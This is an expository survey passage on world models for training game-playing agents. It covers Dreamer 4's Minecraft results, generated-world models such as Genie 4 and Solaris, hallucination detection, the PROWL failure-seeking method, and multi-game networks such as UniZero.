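The main earlier success with diamonds came from VPT, which Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) built at OpenAI without a world model. There is plenty of Minecraft video online, but it doesn't show which keys the players pressed. The team paid contractors to play, recorded their keyboard and mouse inputs, and trained a network on about 2,500 hours of this data to infer actions from video. They then used the network to label 270,000 hours of web video and trained a policy to copy the labelled actions.

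Imitation alone produced a policy that occasionally made a wooden pickaxe. After 194,000 hours of further training with reinforcement learning in the real game, the policy obtained diamonds and diamond pickaxes.

DreamerV3 needed no human data and less than a hundredth as much live play as VPT. It trained on one GPU for nine days, while VPT used 720 GPUs for the same time. But VPT played through the game's normal mouse and keyboard controls, even in the crafting menus, so the two agents did not solve the same problem.

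### Dreamer 4 learns without touching the game

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned only from the contractors' recordings, without playing the game. The recordings contain 2,541 hours of play, or about 183 million steps, somewhat more than DreamerV3 played. Dreamer 4 also has harder controls than DreamerV3, since it acts through the mouse and keyboard. Its input is images of 360 by 640 pixels, with no inventory list.

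Its world model has two parts and 2 billion parameters. The *tokenizer* compresses each frame from about 690,000 colour values to 8,192 numbers, arranged as 256 tokens. It was often trained to reconstruct frames with up to 90% of the picture hidden, which made the generated videos more consistent.

The *dynamics model*, a diffusion model like DIAMOND's, predicts the next frame's tokens from earlier frames and actions. An early version used 64 noise-removal steps per frame and ran at only 0.8 frames per second. Cutting the steps to four made it faster but tripled its error on a standard measure of video quality.

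Dreamer 4 avoids most of that loss by training the network to take long steps. Each long step is trained to match the result of two steps half as long. This and a more efficient network let the final model generate 21 frames per second on one processor, just above Minecraft's speed of 20.

Two more design choices limit compounding error. The network predicts the clean frame directly, because predicting the change from noise to frame caused small errors that built up in long videos. During generation, the model adds a little noise to the earlier frames it takes as input, so that small flaws in its own output have less effect on later frames.

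Training has three phases:

1. The tokenizer and the dynamics model learn to predict the recorded video.
2. The team adds a policy and a reward predictor to the same network. The policy learns to copy the contractors on 20 tasks, such as "mine a log" or "craft a furnace", and the reward predictor learns to recognise when a task is complete.
3. The policy improves on rollouts that start from recorded moments. The world model no longer changes, and only the policy and a new value function learn.

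A model trained mostly on successes would learn that attempts succeed, as the Pong model did after training only on good players. In the second phase, half of the data shows players completing a task, so the dynamics model learns only from the other half, which is a random sample. The dynamics model also doesn't receive the agent's task as input, because it might then learn that diamonds tend to appear when the agent is looking for them.

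### Improving a policy without straying from the data

In StarCraft II, agents that learned only from recordings did badly when they moved too far from human play. The third phase of Dreamer 4 uses a loss that limits the danger:

$$L = \frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} \ln \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+} \ln \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{copy}}\right]$$

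D⁺ contains the imagined steps that went at least as well as the value function predicted, and D⁻ contains the rest. Lowering the loss makes the actions in D⁺ more likely and those in D⁻ less likely. The last term penalises the policy for differing from the copied one, π_copy, over all N steps. The team set α to 0.5 and β to 0.3.

Training uses only the sign of each surprise, not its size. An action that the model overrates by ten points therefore affects training no more than one it overrates by a tenth of a point, although the effect is still in the wrong direction.

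The third phase resembles the frozen-model test that Lu and colleagues ran on Pong, in which a policy trained inside DreamerV3's model lost almost every point. Dreamer 4's task is easier in one respect, because its policy starts out copying human play and stays close to it, so the model has to be accurate only near human play.

### Playing inside the model

Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the world model and attempt 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall or riding a boat. The person could complete 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model they tested.

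Dreamer 4 uses only the last 9.6 seconds of video as context. If a player walks away from a house for longer than that, the model has no record of the house. DreamerV3's recurrent memory has no such fixed limit, but recurrent networks are harder to scale up to varied data. Inventory items also sometimes blur or change in the video Dreamer 4 generates, which is a serious fault because collecting items is central to Minecraft.

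The model needs few recorded actions. Trained on all the video but with actions for only 100 hours of it, about 4% of the total, it kept 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of picture accuracy and 100% on another. When the actions came only from Minecraft's ordinary world, the model still predicted their effects fairly well in the Nether and the End, two very different regions for which its training data included only video without actions. Much of a model's knowledge could therefore come from web video, although these tests measured picture accuracy, not how well an agent trained on the pictures would play.

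### Dreamer 4 against agents that copy

Each agent played 1,000 games of 60 minutes, starting with no items in a random world. The table shows the percentage of games in which each agent obtained each item. "Copying" is a network of the same kind trained from scratch to imitate the contractors. Gemma 3 is a Google model for text and images that the team fine-tuned to imitate them too. "Copying with the world model" is Dreamer 4 after its second phase, before any imagination training.

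| Item | VPT, without live play | Copying | Gemma 3 | Copying with the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
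| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |

Only Dreamer 4 found any diamonds, and it was the first agent to do so after learning from recordings alone. It found them in only seven games (0.7%), so its true success rate is uncertain, but its lead is unlikely to be pure luck. If the last two agents in the table were equally good, Dreamer 4 would find all seven diamonds less than 1% of the time.

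The comparison is somewhat unfair to VPT because all the other agents were given a fixed list of 25 subtasks during play, starting with "mine 10 logs", "make 20 planks" and "make a crafting table" and ending with "mine diamonds". VPT can't take such instructions. Without the list, copying from scratch still beat VPT, but made a stone pickaxe in only 8.8% of games.

### What each ingredient added

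The iron pickaxe is the best item for comparing the ingredients, because diamonds were too rare and nearly every agent could get wood.

The list of subtasks made the largest difference. The agent trained by copying with the world model made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of games without the list and 16.9% with it. The people who wrote the list therefore did most of the long-term planning behind this result.

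The world model's representation came next. With the list, copying reached 0.6% from scratch and 16.9% with the world model. Some of this gain may come from extra data, because the world model learned from all the recordings, while the agent trained from scratch learned only from those that showed a task being completed. But Gemma 3, which was trained on far more data of other kinds, reached only 11.2%. Learning to predict Minecraft seems to teach a network things about the game that general training on pictures and text does not.

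Imagination training raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. It added almost nothing to the rate for the stone pickaxe, which was already 89.4% with copying alone, but it cut the average time to get one from 8.9 minutes to 6.7. The time for the iron pickaxe fell from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. This is better evidence of the model's quality than the 14 tasks a person completed in it, because the policy learned inside the model and then did better in the real game.

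### Where the chain breaks

Small failure rates compound over a long chain of subtasks. An agent that succeeds at each of 12 steps 90% of the time completes the chain in 28% of games. At 95% per step, it completes the chain in 54% of games. To complete it in 90% of games, the agent would need a 99.1% success rate at every step.

Dividing each of Dreamer 4's success rates by the one before it gives a rough success rate for each stage. (It is rough because an agent can occasionally skip a stage, for example by finding iron in a chest.)

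| Stage | Success among games that got this far |
|---|---|
| From nothing to a stone pickaxe | 90% |
| Iron ore | 74% |
| Furnace | 87% |
| Iron ingot | 68% |
| Iron pickaxe | 73% |
| Diamond | 2.4% |

Compounding failures explain why Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in only 29% of games, but not why it found diamonds in only 0.7%. If the search for diamonds had succeeded as often as the stage before it, Dreamer 4 would have found them in about 21% of games. Lack of time is not a good explanation either, since agents that made an iron pickaxe had more than 45 minutes left on average.

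In the last stage, the agent has to find a diamond. A tree is visible from a distance and a crafting menu is always one key away, but a diamond is hidden in rock until the player digs next to it. Games in which the agent found a diamond took 20.7 minutes on average, about seven minutes longer than the average time to an iron pickaxe. Seven minutes is more than 8,000 steps, and with γ = 0.997 a reward that far off has almost no effect on the estimated value. For most of the search, imagination training therefore could not improve the agent's behavior, and the agent had to rely on what it had copied from people.

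Limited memory is another likely cause. A player looking for diamonds has to remember which tunnels lead nowhere, but the agent forgets them after 9.6 seconds.

The recordings also contain far fewer diamonds than logs, so the reward predictor had fewer examples of success to learn from, and fewer rollouts could start near a diamond. The team partly made up for this by training on completed tasks more often than random sampling would.

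Finally, the list of subtasks gives much less help here. It has 24 entries for making and using an iron pickaxe, and one for everything after that. An entry such as "dig down to the level where diamonds are" might have helped, but Hafner and colleagues did not test finer lists or longer memory, so their results can't show which of these causes matters most. They suggest long-term memory and the automatic discovery of subgoals for future work.

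Dreamer 4's higher diamond rate, 0.7% against DreamerV3's 0.4%, doesn't show that it is better at finding diamonds, because the two agents had different setups. Dreamer 4 had harder controls, but also longer games, human recordings and a list of instructions. It needed 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips for training, while DreamerV3 needed one processor.

### Imagination training in 2026

Dreamer 4 learned its rewards as well as its dynamics, which adds another source of error. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extended the simulation lemma to cover this case. For a policy π, the difference between its real and imagined returns is at most

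$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{\gamma L_r (1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\right)}\;\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

The two ε terms are the largest one-step errors in reward and dynamics. The L terms measure how much the reward, the policy and the dynamics change when the situation changes slightly.

Reward errors alone can distort the return. With γ = 0.997, a reward predictor that is 0.001 too high at every step inflates the return by 0.33, a third of the reward for finishing a subtask. Timor and colleagues also show that random reward errors average out over many rollouts, but a consistent bias remains however many the agent generates. More imagined rollouts therefore can't correct a reward predictor that gives a diamond's reward for some other blue block.

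The dynamics term is less useful for a game like Minecraft because it requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1. If two slightly different situations are still equally different one step later, L_f is at least 1, and the condition then allows only a policy whose actions hardly change with the situation. Even in the simple systems where the condition holds, the bound was typically about 65 times larger than the real error.

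*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) trains Dreamer-type agents to estimate how much they can trust each rollout. Using this estimate to filter rollouts raised DreamerV3's scores by up to 23% on three simulated control tasks. In a maze, an agent that acted on this estimate reached the goal at step 190, compared with step 362 for the ordinary version.

Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) presents Dreamer-CDP, which predicts its own next latent state without reconstructing the input image. It matches the standard Dreamer on Crafter, a small two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. DreamerV3 depended heavily on reconstructing its input, so this result suggests that it needed a rich prediction target, which need not be pixels.

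*Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* reports that its agent earned 69.7% of the maximum reward after a million steps on Craftax-classic, a fast version of Crafter, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for human players.

The newest result in Minecraft itself comes from *Embodied Graph* (2026), which describes a world model built around relations. With block breaking again sped up, its agent found diamonds within 5 million steps, a twentieth of DreamerV3's budget. None of the other agents tested did, including DreamerV3, PPO and Rainbow. The result is based on three training runs.

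Open copies of Dreamer 4's world model now exist. *Dreamer-MC* offers code for generating Minecraft video with such a model, and Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026) describes a release that includes the full training code. These projects reproduce only the world model, and training it is the first of Dreamer 4's three phases.

Other Minecraft agents have gone beyond collecting diamonds, using other methods. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes an agent that learned from internet video and can pursue goals it first receives during play. When DreamerV3 appeared in *Nature*, Jeff Clune, who had worked on VPT, told *Scientific American* that an even bigger target was to kill the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. Four Gemini 4 agents did so in October 2026 by writing programs to control their players, as Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of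 Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*.

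## Generated game worlds as training grounds: Genie, MIRA and others

Dreamer 4's simulator covers one game. Other teams have built larger video models that a person can walk around in, and some of them generate a new scene from a sentence of text. Their makers often suggest that agents could practise in them. Every agent so far could train only in games that somebody had already built or recorded, and training in generated scenes would remove that limit.

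### How a video model becomes playable

A playable model generates one frame, or a few, at a time. It takes the recent frames and the player's latest key press as input, generates the next frame, adds that frame to its input and waits for the next key press. An ordinary video generator works on a whole clip at once, so nobody can change what happens halfway through.

Savva, Michel and colleagues (2026) at New York University built *Solaris*, a two-player model of Minecraft, from Matrix Game 2.0, a single-player video model. They first widened the model's input to accept the full range of Minecraft actions, then retrained it so that each frame depended only on earlier ones. Finally, they used Self Forcing to reduce compounding error. In normal training the network receives real past frames, but during play it receives only its own, flaws included. Self Forcing has the network generate a stretch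 of video from its own output during training and corrects the result.

Speed is the next constraint. At 24 frames per second, the model has 42 milliseconds to generate each frame, including the time it takes to consult its memory, which grows quickly. Google bills its newest model, Genie 4, at 240 tokens per frame, or 5,760 per second. A model that kept a full minute of this video in its input would have to consult about 346,000 tokens to generate each new frame. Designers therefore use a limited *context window*, and the model loses any information that falls outside it unless it is still visible.

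### From DOOM to Genie 4

GameNGen, which Google researchers presented in 2024, generated the shooter DOOM at 20 frames per second on a single TPU. The researchers first trained a reinforcement learning agent to play the real game, then trained the video model on recordings of the agent's training, including its clumsy early games. GameNGen could use only a little over three seconds of past play as context. This short memory did less damage because much of DOOM's state, such as health and ammunition, appears on the screen.

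Later that year, the companies Decart and Etched released Oasis, a Minecraft imitation that anyone could try in a browser. Google DeepMind's Genie 2 followed in December and was not limited to one game. It turned an image supplied by the user into a scene that responded to a keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that these scenes could last up to a minute, though most examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* reports that Genie 2 often began to hallucinate well before a minute had passed.

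Genie 3, from August 2025, raised the resolution from 360p to 720p and let users change the scene during play by typing an instruction. *Genie 3*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk by the model's makers, reports that the model stays consistent for minutes. The public version, Project Genie, allowed only 60 seconds at first. In *Project Genie*, Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) warned that its worlds may break the laws of physics and that characters can be hard to control or slow to respond.

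In 2026, some world models simulated a single game and others simulated general worlds. Solaris models Minecraft, and MIRA, from July, models Rocket League, in which cars play football. Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, a general world model, in October. Gangwar (*Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, 2026) describes it as Google's first real-time world model to generate sound, then open only to selected testers. Google opened it to developers in November (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026).

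| Model | Frames per second | Length | Actions | Limits that its makers report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameNGen | 20 | about 3 seconds of memory | DOOM's controls | short memory |
| Genie 3 | 24 | 60 seconds in Project Genie, later 3 minutes | move, jump or rise, turn the camera, text instructions | faulty physics, delayed or weak control |
| Solaris | 20 | training clips mostly 6 to 26 seconds | move, jump, sprint, sneak, look, dig, place, attack, switch items | two players only |
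| Genie 4 | 24 | about a minute, with a cap of 2 minutes for developers | keyboard and mouse, text instructions | drift, weak interaction between characters, unreliable text |

The keyboard controls listed in Google's *Get started with Project Genie* let a Genie 3 user move and look around, but do little else. Solaris has more controls because Minecraft defines what digging or placing a block does. In a world generated from a sentence, a user can type that a door opens, but no fixed rule links a keypress to opening it.

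Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists around a minute of continuous interaction. 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese news report on the developer release, reports a 120-second cap and Google's advice that objects stay most consistent in the first 45 to 90 seconds.

### Forgetting the world behind the camera

Oasis had the most visible memory problem. Willison noted in *Genie 2* that players who looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground would find a new world when they looked back. A screen full of grass fits thousands of different places, so once the earlier frames are out of the context window, the model cannot tell which one the player was standing in. It generates a plausible place because it was trained only to produce plausible output.

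This is another form of partial observability. In a real game, the house behind the player exists whether or not the player remembers it, but in a generated world it exists only in the model's memory. If the house is lost from that memory, the world changes, and an agent would notice only if it remembered the house.

An agent could also exploit this flaw. If looking at the ground makes the model generate new surroundings, an agent trapped in a cave can escape by staring at its feet. An agent trained with reinforcement learning would learn this trick, which would not work in Minecraft.

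Later models are better at keeping scenes consistent. Genie 2 could preserve some parts of a scene after they left the view. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* describes a test of Genie 3 in which trees beside an ancient gate were still in place after 20 and 40 seconds of camera movement. The model uses up to a minute of earlier detail to generate each new frame. It stores no map or 3D objects, so its consistency depends entirely on past frames.

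Genie 4 also works this way, with a rolling window and no lasting 3D scene, and 凤凰网 reports that users cannot return to a session after it ends. Other Gemini models help keep the scene's story coherent, but Google DeepMind says that details and objects still drift over time, and more so with longer sessions, repeated text edits and movement around a scene. Moving around is most of what a player does in a game like Minecraft.

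The problem is stricter for Solaris because two players see the same world. If one places a block, it has to appear in the other's view at the right moment and from the right angle. Savva and colleagues label each player's tokens and let the network compare the two views at every layer. They tested movement, memory, building and agreement between the views, and their design did better than the alternatives they tried. An earlier two-player model, Multiverse, handled only one track of the racing game Gran Turismo 4.

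### Where a model makes things up

Models can invent content because they forget or because their training data is thin. Hansen and Wang (2026), who both worked on TD-MPC2, argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that thin data causes most of these errors. They built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 recordings (427 hours of video) from 210 tasks ranging from robot control to Atari games. It includes the true actions and rewards, and every task has a working simulator, so they could check any prediction against what really happens. They trained a 350-million-parameter model, based on Dreamer 4's design, on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten.

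They found failures at each stage of the model:

- The tokenizer can misread the screen before any prediction starts. Shown a maze that it had never seen, the model put the player and the goal in the right places but drew the walls of a different maze from its training data.
- The dynamics model can ignore the action and continue the video in whatever way the recordings usually did, like a model that has seen only good Pong players.
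- A longer rollout can reach an impossible event. In Pong, the ball jumped back into play at the moment when someone should have scored.

Researchers can test whether a model ignores actions by shuffling them among the recordings and measuring the prediction error again. If the error hardly changes, the model was not using the actions.

### Predicting the mistakes

Hansen and Wang also looked for warning signs that need no correct answer to compare with. One of them takes the predicted latent state ẑ, decodes it into a picture and encodes the picture again:

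$$u_r = \lVert \hat{z} - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat{z})) \rVert$$

ẑ survives the round trip almost unchanged if it resembles the tokenizer's training data, but not if it describes a strange mixture of two mazes. Another sign is how much the prediction keeps changing in the later steps of noise removal, since it settles quickly when the model is confident about the next frame. The last sign is how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise.

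All three signals rise when a lot is happening on the screen, whether or not the model is wrong. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each by m, the usual change in the latent state per step. With invented numbers, a signal of 0.2 in a nearly still scene where m is 0.1 becomes 2, while a signal of 0.5 in a busy scene where m is 1 stays at 0.5, so the still scene is more suspect.

All three signals rose with the true error on 9,000 recorded 24-frame sequences that the model had not trained on. Maps of four tasks showed that the failures clustered at the edges of the region the recordings covered.

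In games of chance, the disagreement signal would make even a perfect model look unreliable, because different random seeds should give different results. Simulus's exploration bonus avoids this by comparing copies of the predictor.

### Filling the gaps in the data

The least demanding remedy is to change how the existing data is sampled. MMBench2 has 260 recordings for each training task, but an Atari recording can last 1,000 steps and a robot-arm recording only 25. As a result, the 20 longest tasks supply 26% of the frames and the 20 shortest supply 0.7%. Hansen and Wang sampled every task equally, so any 20 tasks make up about 10% of the training and the share of the 20 shortest rises roughly 14-fold. This reduced all three warning signs and improved the rollouts without extra resources.

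It does not help with rare moments inside a task, though. Scored points make up the same small share of the Pong data as before the change.

Warning signs of hallucination guided the collection of new data for tasks the model had never seen. The model predicts the results of several courses of action 32 steps ahead and picks the one with the highest predicted hallucination. An agent then carries out 16 steps of it in the real simulator before planning again. With as few as 50 real recordings collected this way, the model adapted to the new tasks and performed almost as well as it did with data from human players.

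Hansen and Wang's results support the claim that more even data coverage reduces hallucination, but not their stronger conclusion that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue". Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because Liu and Tang's two networks learned from the same recordings of Freeway and still differed greatly in how many rewards they drew.

### PROWL: paying a player to find the faults

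*PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) takes the search for weak spots further by training a policy whose only goal is to make the world model fail. Most of the team works at Odyssey, which builds such models. They point out that people who record their Minecraft play mostly do common things successfully, so the recordings contain few of the moments where a model most needs practice.

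Their world model started as Wan2.1, a public text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters, and learned Minecraft from recordings of people looking for caves. It generates 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds, at a time. The loop then runs as follows:

1. A policy that starts as a copy of VPT, OpenAI's imitation of human players, plays the real game.
2. The world model predicts the same stretch of play from its opening frames and the policy's actions.
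3. The difference between the prediction and the real video gives the policy its reward.
4. The worst predictions go into a store, and the world model trains on a mixture of half stored failures and half ordinary recordings.

The reward for a stretch of play τ is

$$\text{score}(\tau) = z(\text{latent error}) + \lambda\, z(\text{motion error}) + \Delta(\text{latent error})$$

where z rescales each error relative to the others in the store. Motion error compares how the picture moves with how it should have moved, which catches a model that draws a convincing scene but turns the camera the wrong way. The last term is the change in error since the previous check. When the model has learned to handle a case, its error falls, this term becomes negative and the case loses priority.

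This reward favors whatever behavior most easily causes errors, so the training loss includes a penalty for playing differently from the original VPT. With the penalty set to 0.5, the policy learned to spin the camera wildly, moving it about twice as fast as policies with a stronger penalty. The world model used its capacity to learn to draw the spinning, which produced visual glitches instead of better predictions. Penalties of 1.0 and 1.5 prevented this.

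Güzel and colleagues compared PROWL's model with one given the same amount of extra training on play by the unchanged VPT policy, which is the right control because any further training might help. PROWL's model predicted better on three kinds of task it had not trained on (making a waterfall, a village house and an animal pen), on failures that other versions of the policy had found, on new combinations of actions, and over longer rollouts of 10.8 seconds. However, the researchers tested each setting on the evaluations they expected it to suit, so the four results do not all come from one model.

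All four also measure prediction, and none tests whether an agent that practises in the improved model plays Minecraft better. Both this method and Hansen and Wang's data collection need the real environment to show what should have happened. That environment is available for Minecraft, but a stained-glass landscape that Genie 4 has made from a prompt has no original, so nobody can collect the missing data or, in most cases, even tell that a prediction was wrong.

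### Does practice in a generated world carry over?

The deciding test is whether an agent trained in the generated world plays a real game better than a matching agent without that training. Few studies have run this test, and all of them used models of specific games.

The clearest positive result comes from Dreamer 4, whose policy started from human play, and the clearest negative one from the frozen models of Pong, where new policies started from random actions.

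*Imagined Autocurricula*, a 2025 paper also led by Güzel, tested whether agents trained only inside a learned world model could handle levels missing from the model's training data. The model learned from recorded play of procedurally generated games, which build a new level each time. An automatic curriculum favoured imagined situations from which the agent still had something to learn. The agents did well on the unseen levels, so what they learned in a generated world did transfer, but those levels came from games the model had already learned.

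Such a curriculum also risks filling up with the world model's mistakes, as PROWL shows. It looks for situations that are hard for the agent, which tend to be unusual, and a world model is least reliable where it has little training data. Hansen and Wang's warning signs could help filter out these mistakes, though they used the signs to collect data rather than to choose what an agent trains on.

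With the Genie models, Google DeepMind has mainly shown transfer in the opposite direction, from games to generated worlds. The Decoder reported in 2025 that the company was testing SIMA, its agent for following instructions in 3D games, in worlds made by Genie 3. Like Dreamer 4's model, Genie 3 is not given the agent's goal, so it cannot simply generate what the agent is looking for. The company later found that SIMA's successor, SIMA 2, could follow instructions in Genie 3 scenes it had never seen.

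Those runs tested whether skills from ordinary games carry over to an unfamiliar generated world. They also show that Genie 3 responds to an agent's key presses consistently enough for the agent to reach a goal. But an agent that already has the skills can succeed without learning anything there. Showing that such worlds are useful for training would require SIMA 2 to practise in them and then score higher in a commercial game than a copy that had not. More than a year after Genie 3 appeared, the Genie 4 page still lists worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills under "Future applications". In the page's robotics example, Genie 4 receives a plan from Gemini 4 Argon as text captions and draws a robot carrying it out, which is weak evidence that a real robot would succeed.

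MIRA would be well suited to the missing test of whether an agent trained in a generated game can play the real one. It generates Rocket League, so the agent could then play the actual game, which has a clear score and many human players.

### Unlimited practice at six dollars a minute

Google DeepMind argues that Genie 3 offers agents an "unlimited curriculum" of worlds. An agent that trains in one imperfect copy of a game learns that copy's errors. If it trains in thousands of different worlds, each wrong in its own way, the errors may cancel out, so that the agent learns what the worlds share, such as that walls block the way and unsupported things fall. Users can add more variety through text instructions, for example by putting an obstacle in the agent's path halfway through. Variety may matter more than accuracy for an agent meant to cope with games it has never seen.

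Training an agent in many generated worlds keeps it from adapting to their errors only if the errors differ from world to world. Drift, forgetting and slow controls occur in every world that a given model generates, so the agent would adapt to them anyway.

On a fast connection, Genie 4 takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, or 5 to 12 frames, to show the effect of a key press, according to 凤凰网. Minecraft agents choose an action every 0.05 seconds. A policy that learned to dodge with a half-second delay would dodge too early in a game without that delay.

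Training in Genie 4 would also be expensive. Google charges $17.50 per million tokens of video, or about $363 an hour and 0.4 cents per frame. DreamerV3 played about 1,400 hours of Minecraft in each run, which would cost roughly half a million dollars in Genie 4. VPT's 194,000 hours of reinforcement learning would cost about $70 million. Google itself probably pays less than the public price, and a laboratory can run an open model such as Solaris on its own machines. But the real game needs so little computing power that DreamerV3 ran 64 copies of it alongside a single graphics processor.

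The usage limits are just as restrictive. Developers on the highest of three paid levels can run 10 sessions at once and make 1,000 requests a day. If each request opened a full two-minute session, they could collect 33 hours of play a day and would need six weeks to match DreamerV3's 1,400 hours. A session also keeps running, and costing money, after the connection drops unless the developer's program ends it.

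A two-minute session is long enough for an agent to practise opening a door or crossing a river, but too short to make diamond tools, which takes a good player 20 minutes. The agent also cannot resume a session once it has ended.

Rewards may be a harder problem than cost. Genie 4 returns pictures and sound but no score. Another model could evaluate from the video whether the agent succeeded, but any consistent bias in the evaluator would carry over into what the agent learns, as Timor and colleagues showed for learned rewards in general. The evaluator also couldn't rely on a score display, because Genie 4 is likely to get a counter that changes during play wrong. Google DeepMind says that legible text often appears only when the user includes it in the world description.

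Generated worlds also lack fixed rules. In Minecraft, a wooden pickaxe always takes three planks and two sticks, so a player can learn this and plan around it. In a generated world, the outcome of hitting a tree depends on what usually follows similar images, so the tree may give wood one time and nothing the next. An agent can learn to move and look around there, but it can't learn a long plan whose steps depend on each other. Generated worlds also fall short in simulating opponents, which account for most of the difficulty of StarCraft II. Google DeepMind calls interactions among several independent characters an ongoing research challenge.

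Genie 4 has the same drawback as SimPLe for training on a game that already runs on a computer, because the real game takes less compute to run and is more accurate. Genie 4 makes more sense for training robots and for teaching skills that should work in environments nobody has built yet.

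## One learned model for many games

Genie 4 can generate a new world on request, but nobody has shown that practice in such a world makes an agent better at a real game. Other researchers have taken a more direct approach by training one world model on many existing games.

### Three meanings of "general"

A *general algorithm* learns many games with the same settings but trains a new network for each. MuZero and DreamerV3 are general in this sense. MuZero's 57 Atari agents share no weights, so nothing learned from Pong carried over to Breakout.

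*A multi-game network* learns a fixed list of games with a single set of weights, and then plays those same games.

*A model for unseen games* makes useful predictions about a game that was missing from its training.

Zhu writes the goal of a generalist agent as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{e,g}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_g(s_t,a_t)\right]\right]$$

where e is the environment, g is the task and r_g is the reward for that task. A general algorithm solves the inner part separately for each game, with a new policy π each time. A multi-game network needs one π that does well on average over a known list. The third goal is the hardest because e and g can be ones that the agent has never met.

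### Eight Atari games in one network

*UniZero* (2024) introduced an agent that searches a latent model, as MuZero does, but uses a transformer that reads the recent history of latent states and actions. In the multi-game version, one image encoder and one transformer serve every game. Each game has its own *heads*, small output networks that predict the next latent state, reward, policy and value. At every training step, the agent averages the losses from several games and updates the shared network once.

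The researchers compared one network trained on eight games with eight separate networks, one per game, and with a multi-game MuZero that had a consistency loss like EfficientZero's. The table shows results for three of the games and human-normalized scores over all eight.

| Agent | Alien | Pong | Seaquest | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniZero, one network | 1,003 | 19 | 713 | 46% | 41% |
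| UniZero, one network per game | 580 | 18 | 750 | 32% | 17% |
| MuZero, one network | 590 | −1 | 600 | 22% | 9% |

The big improvement in Alien may come from transfer between games. Alien is a maze game like Ms. Pac-Man, and its latent states were more spread out than those of other games, perhaps because it resembles those games. Ms. Pac-Man did not benefit, scoring 989 in the shared network and 1,012 in its own. Some of Alien's gain may also come from network size, since the multi-game network was larger and a larger transformer improved learning in all eight games.

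The advantage disappeared with more games. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single UniZero network trained on all 26 games of Atari 100k had a mean score of 31%, against 38% for 26 networks each trained on one game.

### Gradient conflict

A network learns by moving its weights in the direction that lowers its loss, which it finds from the gradient. Games that share weights can need opposite changes. The gradients g₁ and g₂ of two games *conflict* if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees:

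$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert} < 0$$

Suppose the loss gradient for two shared weights is (4, 1) on Pong and (−1, 1) on Seaquest. The cosine between these gradients is about −0.5, so they conflict. Their sum is (3, 2), which is dominated by Pong's larger gradient. A small gradient descent step using this sum lowers Pong's loss but raises Seaquest's, because (−1, 1) · (3, 2) = −1 is negative.

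Pu and colleagues found that the eight-game version of UniZero soon mastered Pong, but its scores in Seaquest and Chopper Command rose at first and then collapsed.

### Loss of plasticity

The collapse coincided with signs that the network was losing its *plasticity*, its ability to keep learning from new data. More of its neurons became *dormant*, with outputs close to zero. A dormant neuron receives almost no gradient, so it tends to stay that way. The latent states also grew much larger, and their *effective rank* fell:

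$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

Here p_k is the k-th singular value's share of the sum of all singular values, which measures how strongly a layer's activity uses its k-th main direction. If a layer uses four directions equally, its effective rank is 4. If one direction has a 97% share and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, which leaves little room to represent eight different games.

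These measurements show that the problems occurred together, but they don't establish which came first. Pu and colleagues suspect that gradients from easy games outweighed those from harder ones, and that the shared network then stopped keeping separate features for each game.

### What fixed the collapse

They tried five changes to UniZero on the eight games:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Give the network a label for the current game | faster learning at first, little lasting benefit |
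| Use a vision transformer to encode the screen | no significant difference |
| Force the latent state to a fixed scale | no collapse, but lower final scores |
| Adjust the games' gradients to reduce conflict | mixed results, and 40% more time per training step |
| Use a mixture of experts | the largest and most consistent gain |

A *mixture of experts* replaces some layers of the transformer with several parallel networks, called experts. The resulting agent, ScaleZero, sends each piece of input through one expert that all games share and one of eight others, which a small router picks. If the router picks different experts for Pong and Seaquest, the two games' gradients no longer update the same weights in those experts.

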